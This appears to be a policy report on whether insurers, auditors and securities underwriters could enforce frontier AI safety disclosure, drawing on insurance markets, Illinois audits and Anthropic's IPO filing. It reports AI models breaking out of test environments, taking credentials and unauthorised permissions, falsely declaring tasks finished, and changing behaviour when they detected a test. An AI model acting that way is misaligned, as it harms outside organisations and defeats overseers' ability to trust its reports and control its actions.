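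Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some go well beyond the standard forms. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim that results from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions.

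The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. An insurer may still pay a victim under silent cover, but such cover is useless for disclosure, because an insurer that never thought about AI won't have asked about it. Excluding AI is little better, because the insurer then has no reason to care whether the customer's model is safe.

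Specialist AI policies do require insurers to ask questions. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base these policies on simulated tests of how frequently a model makes mistakes, which creates a de facto audit. The reinsurer Munich Re covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The standard is aimed at companies that sell or use agents, so it is a poor guide to whether a developer has tested if a frontier model could help with weapons.

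The terms can be narrow. Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, which at least requires the customer to name the model. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could apply to most AI systems, since Anthropic concedes in its filing for a stock market listing that developers cannot fully control any given output. Leading cyber insurers have confirmed that they cover some AI losses, but Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million cyber policy might pay at most $500,000 on an AI claim.

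Frontier developers have ordinary business insurance and some extra cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Another person said the real figure was significantly lower, but everyone agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. A captive can help a company set money aside, but it is unlikely to uncover anything its owner wants to hide.

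Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to the company's IPO filing (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In the same filing, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The public has this information because of securities law, which requires a company to describe its risks to investors, and not because of any insurance rule.

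| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for model errors | Up to $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in 2025 | Up to $300 million, disputed as too high |
| Property damage that counts as catastrophic in California | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Most cover that any one company has bought, for all its risks, on Trout's estimate | $20 billion at most |

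George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo would presumably like to sell more cover, but the developers' own filings and the reported limits support his claim.

### Can insurers do a regulator's work?

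*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case for relying on insurers. Like a regulator, an insurer has to work out how likely an accident is and which precautions are worth their cost. Trout summarises why an insurer would try to prevent accidents even though they create the demand for insurance. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Lower premiums for safer customers also attract more of them, and a customer's willingness to take precautions helps the insurer identify who is low-risk. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

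Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often don't make their customers safer. They may underprice a risk to win business, or fail to coordinate with other insurers. A liability insurer may also find it cheaper to help its customer win lawsuits than to reduce the risk of harm. In that case it might encourage box-ticking, or help hide the information that a disclosure duty is meant to reveal.

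Both sides accept that insurance can reduce harm in some industries. They disagree about how often it does so after accounting for moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when somebody else will pay. They even disagree about deductibles, the part of a loss the customer bears. Abraham and Schwarcz regard a deductible as the absence of insurance, so they give the insurer no credit for the care a deductible encourages. Trout thinks a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest.

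Trout works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, although the company did not fund his article. He cites evidence on both sides, which makes him fairly persuasive. In one study he cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring by their insurer in return for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer still once monitored. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Research on directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, found that insurers often do little to limit corporate misconduct. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued.

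#### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because the technology changes quickly and the customer knows much more than the insurer. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined more than 100 policies filed with American state regulators, along with the application forms and pricing formulas. The forms could be long but had gaps, particularly about the security of the applicant's suppliers. Some insurers charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on the applicant's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for the security measures on the form. A company that answered every question honestly could therefore pay the same as a careless competitor.

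But the answers can be informative. In 2023 a research unit at Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared its clients' security questionnaires with their cyber claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were about one-sixth as likely to have had an incident as those that didn't. This is only a correlation. Those companies probably take other precautions too, and the broker sells advice on the subject. Still, the result suggests that an insurer with enough claims can learn which questions are worth asking, though nobody has enough claims from frontier AI to do this.

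What happens after an incident is more worrying. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. It found that lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court. Some told investigators not to write down recommendations, or restricted who at the company could see the conclusions. Trout cites related work by Schwarcz and Wolff, which found that insurers contributed to this by hiring the lawyers. Those insurers reduced their customers' liability but made future harm more likely.

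An AI insurer would face the same temptation after an escape like the one in July, and the White House accord of September 2026 could add to it. The investor David Sacks suggested in a social media post, described by Hindustan Times, that an insurer could sometimes deny D&O cover because of a safety issue reported internally under the accord. He thought this would give the accord some force. It could also give executives a reason to keep such issues out of writing.

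### Why a catastrophe is hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but no AI catastrophe has happened for them to learn from. They can instead model how a loss would happen, as they do for hurricanes and terrorism. Trout concludes from case studies that insurers can generally price dangers they know about but can't measure exactly, and struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

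Correlated claims are a separate difficulty. Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI, and that each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims:

1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million a year

The total would very rarely exceed $20 million. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that hits all of them. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs about 50 times as much money in reserve, and premiums have to cover the cost of holding it. After several years without a claim, the insurer would also still know almost nothing about whether it had set the right price. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb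 one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims from the same AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder.

Insurers can protect themselves from all this with a low limit or an exclusion, but then they have less reason to investigate. Suppose that a thorough inspection of a developer would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The inspection is worth $50 million a year to society. Its value to the insurer depends on the most that the policy would pay:

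| Policy limit | What the insurer expects to save each year |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $250,000 |
| $300 million | $1.5 million |
| $5 billion | $25 million |

With a $50 million limit, it wouldn't make sense for the insurer to spend more than $250,000 on the inspection, which wouldn't buy much testing of a frontier model. Trout similarly finds that insurers make more effort before an accident when the limits are large and the risks catastrophic, because they can't wait for claims data. Current policies are at the low-limit end of this table. Most also exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover several of the disasters that disclosure laws are meant to address.

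Losses can also exceed the developer's assets. A start-up with $200 million can't lose more than that, whether its model does $1 billion of damage or $10 billion. If it bought $10 billion of insurance, most of the premium would go toward protecting other people. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and it will usually choose to be underinsured. Trout doesn't think this explains much about the largest developers, which have enormous assets. He puts more weight on their race for market share and their founders' overconfidence, which would also tend to make them buy too little insurance.

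### Compulsory insurance

The usual model for a mandate is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to invest in nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Act combines private and public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. Today, an American operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each large nuclear site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

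Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts this to frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for harm from a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove negligence, liability would be capped, and the developer would have to insure against it. The words "easily could have" are useful for disclosure because they give the insurer a reason to ask about near misses, most of which California does not require developers to report.

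In his later article, Trout argues against a broad requirement to insure against every kind of AI accident, because it would mostly affect small losses, where he finds little sign that the market has failed. He prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophes. It would bar captives that insure only their owner and encourage the few major developers to form a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. For disasters too large for any private insurer to cover, he has also suggested that the government charge premiums based on risk. How much a developer would have to disclose under each arrangement depends on what the insurer would need to know to set a price.

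| Arrangement | What the developer would probably have to disclose | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mandate | Answers to a standard application form | Ordinary insurers |
| Nuclear-style liability with compulsory cover | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and near misses | Insurers that cover catastrophes |
| Narrow mandate with one specialist insurer | The same in more depth, with continuing access | The specialist insurer |
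| Government cover for the largest losses | Enough to calculate a premium based on risk | A public authority |

Only government insurance would give officials the information without a further rule. Under the private arrangements, the legislature would still have to require insurers to report refusals or share their files, but a developer could no longer avoid disclosure by going without insurance.

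A mutual insurer would have an unusually strong reason to find out the truth about its members' risks, since the members would pay for each other's accidents. But the members are also competitors, so the insurer's inspectors would have to keep what they learned about one member's unreleased model from the others. If there were only one insurer, its refusal to cover a developer could shut that developer down. The insurer would in effect be a private licensing authority, and developers would need a way to appeal its decisions.

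The nuclear comparison has limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. Reactors are also few, large and slow to change, while a developer can alter a model several times between policy renewals. Trout himself calls compulsory insurance a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

A mandate would also have to settle what happens when a developer lies to its insurer. If the insurer can refuse to pay, the developer has a strong reason to be honest, but the victims of an accident may go without compensation because of a false answer they knew nothing about. Compulsory motor insurance often makes the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the driver. An insurer could recover the money from a developer with tens of billions of dollars, but it would bear most of the loss if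 it insured the start-up with $200 million, so it would have to find the missing test before it sold the policy.

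## Could auditors and securities underwriters carry them?

Auditors and securities underwriters have to check a developer before anything goes wrong, because other people rely on their word. An auditor gives an opinion on whether the developer has followed the rules. An underwriter puts its name on the document used to sell the developer's shares to investors. Either might find the embarrassing test that Larch left out of its risk assessment, if it had a good enough reason to look.

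### Yearly audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers covered by Illinois's new act must hire an outside auditor every year. No other state requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with earlier laws, which rely on documents that developers write about themselves.

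According to the National Law Review (2026), the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor judges whether the developer is in "substantial compliance" with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff do what it has promised. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

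To find Larch's missing test, the auditor would have to compare the tests Larch's engineers ran with those in its published summary. That takes access to internal records, which the act also regulates, according to LegiScan. The auditor would then have to decide whether a company that hid one bad result was still in substantial compliance. A developer could also follow a lax framework, pass the audit and release a dangerous model.

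The independence rule may be hard to apply. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. A strict reading of the rule could disqualify most of them, while a loose one would allow audits by a firm that hopes for more work from the developer.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take reports of misconduct. A register gives auditors a reason to avoid misconduct, though it doesn't show whether they are competent.

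In its original form, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model later hurt someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. Developers might accept much closer inspection in return for that protection. But they would also choose which organisation to apply to, and an organisation could attract more customers by setting easy standards.

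### A duty on the evaluator itself

Illinois receives the audit through the developer. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts, outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and would have to tell it directly about any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. This is an intermediary duty in the strict sense, because the law would place it on a firm other than the developer, and the evaluator would have to report its own findings even if its client objected.

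The duty covers only the enumerated risks, which are presumably the ones that would let the government seek to block a model: a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, on roughly the scale that California calls catastrophic. Larch's missing test would trigger the duty only if it showed that such a disaster was close. An evaluator who found that Larch had hidden mediocre results for a year would not have to report it under this clause.

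Auditors of American listed companies have had a similar duty since 1995. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must first tell the client's management. If the act is material to the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC directly.

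The Government Accountability Office found that the SEC had received fewer than 30 of these reports by May 2003, although the period included the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Some auditors may have used the threat of a report to make a board act. But each stage also gives an auditor another chance to decide that a problem isn't serious enough to take to the next one. Anthropic's draft has fewer stages, though a nervous evaluator could still find reasons to doubt that a risk was imminent.

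### What an underwriter has to check

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. SEC staff comment on drafts, but they don't judge whether the shares are a good investment.

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers of a security sue if its registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but an underwriter can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably and then had reasonable grounds to believe the registration statement was true.

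American courts have applied this defence strictly. In 1968 a federal court ruled that the underwriters of BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys that went bankrupt soon after selling bonds, had not made a reasonable investigation. The underwriters' lawyers had asked the managers sensible questions and believed the answers, without reading the contracts and minutes that would have contradicted them. In the WorldCom case in 2004, a judge ruled that underwriters could not simply rely on audited accounts if there were warning signs. The banks eventually paid about $6 billion to settle with investors.

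Suppose Larch sells shares to the public, and claims in its prospectus that it tests every model thoroughly and has found no serious danger. Its bank would have good reason to:

- ask for the full test results and the incident log
- question the safety staff as well as the executives
- compare their answers with the prospectus
- ask again just before the sale, in case anything had changed

The bank might still have a defence if Larch forged the log, but it would struggle to defend itself if nobody had asked for the log.

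Larch might prefer to write that it *believes* its models are safe. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion. An unfavourable test is a good example.

The bank has less checking to do on audited accounts because an accounting firm has agreed to be named as the expert on them and can be sued for its own mistakes. Safety claims usually have no such expert. If an outside evaluator wrote a safety report and agreed to be named as its author in the prospectus, it could become liable too. That liability would make evaluators more careful, or more reluctant to be named.

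### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft registration statement. It published the statement on 26 October, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

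OpenAI has delayed its own listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to go public in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts the likely date in the first half of that year.

About 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing concern risks. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, needed only 38 for its own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's disclosures on safety include the following:

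- **Break-ins.** Four models reached outside computer systems during security tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*).
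- **A training delay.** Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft.
- **Misbehaviour.** Models from Anthropic and other companies had bypassed network restrictions, given themselves unauthorised permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the results (Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*). Some also changed their behaviour when they detected a test.
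- **Poor measurement.** Anthropic's evidence of how much AI speeds up its own research comes largely from "lagging indicators", so it may notice an acceleration late (Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*).

Anthropic had announced intrusions at three organisations in July, so the filing probably added detail more than news, although NDTV calls the break-ins previously undisclosed. The underwriters' contribution is also unclear. The risk section was longer than the one in a confidential filing that Reuters had seen, perhaps because questions from banks, lawyers and SEC staff led the company to disclose more, or because Anthropic had more to report by then.

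A long list of risks also protects the company, because an investor it has warned will find it hard to sue. Anthropic told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That warning is frank, but a regulator would need to know which safeguards had failed and why. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company played down the danger and treated most problems of controlling its models as ordinary engineering.

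The filing is more precise about money, including the company's ties to compute providers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon and Google, two of its main suppliers, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

### Investors and everyone else

Section 11 covers only people who bought the shares, and it limits what they can recover. The calculation starts from the price the buyer paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. Suppose Larch also sold its shares at $83, and they also first traded at $111.50. If Larch's prospectus was false and the buyers still held their shares when they sued, the most they could recover per share would be:

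| Price paid | Value when the buyer sues | Buyer's loss | Most the buyer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $60 | $23 | $23 |
| $111.50 | $60 | $51.50 | $23 |
| $111.50 | $90 | $21.50 | Nothing |

The defendants can reduce these sums further by proving that something else caused part of the fall. An underwriter's total liability normally can't exceed the price of the shares it sold. For a bank that sold a tenth of an offering as large as Anthropic's, that limit is about $8 billion, still enough to make it careful. But the bank owes nothing under Section 11 for a false safety claim as long as the shares stay above the offer price.

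Some buyers may not be able to sue. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must show that their shares came from the registration statement they challenge. Anthropic let its non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal. If those shares came from outside the registered offering, a buyer on the exchange could struggle to prove that their own shares came from it.

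Section 11 gives no claim to people who never bought shares. Suppose one of Larch's models shuts down a hospital's computers and patients die. If Larch had hidden this risk, its shareholders might have a claim under Section 11, but the patients' families would not. If Larch had described the risk accurately, nobody would have a claim under that section. The families could still sue for negligence, and the prospectus might help them prove that Larch knew of the danger. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

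Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing covers only AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harm AI could do to everyone else, and suggests his own register of 103 AI risks as a starting point. Several of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, don't appear to involve Anthropic's products, so their omission isn't surprising. But his general point holds, because an underwriter has a reason to ask about harm to outsiders only when that harm could affect the share price.

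### After the listing

An underwriter's work largely ends with the offering, but a listed company has to keep investors informed. The four-business-day disclosure rule for material cybersecurity incidents now applies to Anthropic. It did not apply to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI was unlisted. Anthropic would have to disclose an incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, according to CNA. The theft of a frontier model's weights would very probably count as material even if it hurt nobody, so the rule is stricter than California's on this point, and the disclosure is public.

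The rule is much less helpful when a model attacks somebody other than its developer. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the reporting company's own systems or the information in them. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company, the break-in might not meet that definition unless the escape also compromised the developer's systems.

The four days also start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, though it may not delay that decision unreasonably. A $200 million loss is only 0.01% of the value of a $2 trillion company. Damage to the company's reputation could still make the incident material, but the company makes that judgment first.

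Shareholders who dislike what they read have limited options. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public investors can sell their shares but can't outvote them. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who lost money because of that promise could sue if he knew it was false. But courts often dismiss such claims when the promise is general, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it.

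### The record of paid gatekeepers

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, asked in *Understanding Enron* (2002) why a firm with more than 2,000 audit clients would risk its reputation for one of them. In theory, investors can trust a gatekeeper such as an auditor because its reputation is worth far more than any single fee.

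Coffee gave two explanations. The first was that misconduct had become less risky and more profitable for auditors. During the 1990s, Congress and the Supreme Court made it much harder for investors to sue them, while the auditors' income from consulting for the same clients grew. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen could have lost both fees if it had objected to the accounts.

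Coffee's other explanation was the stock market bubble. When prices keep rising, investors pay little attention to gatekeepers, so a gatekeeper gains nothing from a reputation for care. As late as October 2001, 16 of the 17 analysts who covered Enron still recommended its shares. Whether AI shares are in a bubble is a matter of opinion, but Anthropic's rose by a third on their first day of trading, despite 94 pages of warnings. If a bank had insisted on stronger warnings, its client and the buyers probably wouldn't have thanked it.

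Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work.

It isn't clear that consulting was the main problem. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail. In 2023 the inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed, compared with 39% in 2024. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the average audit may be better. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned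 to inspect and revised their work on those audits.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a more radical remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had another team repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

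This is the strongest evidence for changing who hires a developer's auditor, although smoke is much easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model. Illinois already charges large developers fees, so it could pay auditors from a common fund without much new administration. Choosing auditors at random would work less well if only three or four firms had the expertise, since each would soon have audited every developer. The state could still have a second team rerun a few of a developer's tests without warning and check that the published summary included every result.

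## What do disclosure duties cost developers of different sizes?

Very few AI companies have any duties under the three state disclosure laws. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, though other major labs would probably cross it soon. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue, so it covers some much smaller companies.

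### Three developers

Larch, the developer with $600 million in revenue, trains its models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Rowan, a firm of 100 people with $20 million in revenue, trains a model with just over 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $21 million in computing at $3 an hour. Alder, a start-up, spends $50,000 on chips to adapt somebody else's open model for law firms. All three do business in the three states and in the EU.

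| | Alder | Rowan | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Nothing | Framework, full transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | As in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | As in New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Usually nothing as a model developer | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | The same as Rowan |

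Rowan's duties depend most on where it operates. It is a tenth of the way to the American threshold, but in the EU it has almost all the same duties as Larch.

Alder avoids disclosure duties almost everywhere. The Illinois act is not aimed at the AI tools that most businesses build or customise in-house, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). In the EU, Alder would become a model developer itself if modifying the open model took more than a third of the compute used to train it. If the original training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Alder could spend about $2 million before passing that limit.

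The European Commission's guidelines set a fallback limit for companies that don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or only about $70,000 of compute. Alder's $50,000 project is still under the limit, but one twice as large would not be. Above the limit, Alder would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. A start-up can avoid the fallback by choosing an open model whose developer has published its training compute.

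A fourth kind of company trains above 10^26 FLOP but has no more than $500 million in revenue. All three states require it to publish the short transparency report and to report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers. The company's main cost is keeping someone available who can recognise a reportable incident and file within 72 hours, and it faces no fine under these clauses if it fails to do so.

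The revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in July does not take on the heavier duties until January. An earlier version of the Illinois act, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also gave newly large developers 90 days before the audit duty applied.

### Relief for small firms

The states relieve small developers mainly by exempting them from the disclosure duties. As SB 53 progressed, California's legislators excluded models below the compute threshold, simplified the disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York also exempts academic research by its accredited colleges and universities.

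Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Rowan's model cost more than $5 million, but the bill would not cover the firm as long as its total spending stayed below $100 million.

A fixed compute threshold also exempts more developers over time than its drafters may have intended. Reason Foundation cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the compute in about four and a half years. Rowan could then match today's frontier models without having to report to any state. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect because more companies can afford to reach the threshold.

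The EU reduces some duties for small firms rather than exempting them. Under its template for the training summary, most developers list the top 10% of the websites they scraped, by amount of content. A small or medium-sized firm (one with fewer than 250 staff that also meets a financial limit) can list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. Under the Code of Practice, smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply and can ask the AI Office for help with some evaluations. But Rowan still has to evaluate its model, and testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires the same specialists at a developer with 100 employees as at one with 5,000.

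Fines are another problem for small developers. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, caps a small firm's fines for most breaches at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but for providers of general-purpose models of any size, the cap is the higher of the two. If Rowan's turnover is €20 million, 3% of it is €600,000, so its maximum fine is the fixed sum of €15 million. The Commission has to set fines proportionately, so Rowan is unlikely to face the maximum, but its investors will still ask about it.

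### What the cost estimates measure

Estimates of what disclosure costs a frontier developer are scarce, and the best-known figures measure other things.

The most relevant official estimate comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 proposal on quarterly reports. The agency expected companies to spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among the maximum of 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The estimate covers answering the agency's questions about safety tests, but not running the tests. The rule never took effect, so nobody has compared the estimate with actual reporting time.

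The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures concern products such as recruitment software and predate the duties legislators added for general-purpose models, so they are almost useless for estimating Rowan's costs.

State legislative committees mostly estimate what a bill will cost the state. New York and Illinois now pass part of that cost on to developers by charging each large frontier developer a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering their laws. Neither law specifies whether this means equal shares or shares in proportion to revenue. Suppose a state spends $5 million a year, and Larch is one of five large developers, with the other four each having $60 billion in revenue. Larch would pay $1 million if the shares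 were equal, but about $12,500 if they were in proportion to revenue.

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. In November 2025, it estimated that the federal government would save $600 billion through 2035 if federal law displaced state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

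About 94% of the estimated savings are taxes on growth that may not happen. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which the CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Most of those laws have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The estimate doesn't measure what it costs Larch to write a framework, and citing it as the cost of frontier disclosure would be a mistake.

### Fixed and variable costs

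Some costs are fixed, meaning they stay about the same however large the developer is. They include working out which laws cover the company, writing a framework, setting up an incident procedure and opening an anonymous reporting channel for staff. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to start with a memorandum on whether the law covers them, recording the model's compute, the group's revenue and its links to New York. A company far below the thresholds can write this memorandum in an afternoon, while one close to them may need lawyers and engineers to agree on how to calculate the figures.

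Variable costs rise with activity. A developer that releases six models in a year writes six transparency reports, and one that uses powerful models throughout its own business has more to assess and more incidents to investigate.

Fixed costs weigh more on a small firm because it has less revenue to spread them over. If the fixed part of compliance costs $2 million a year, which is only an assumption, the burden looks like this:

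| Developer | Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan | $20 million | 10% |
| Larch | $600 million | 0.33% |
| A leading laboratory | $60 billion | 0.003% |

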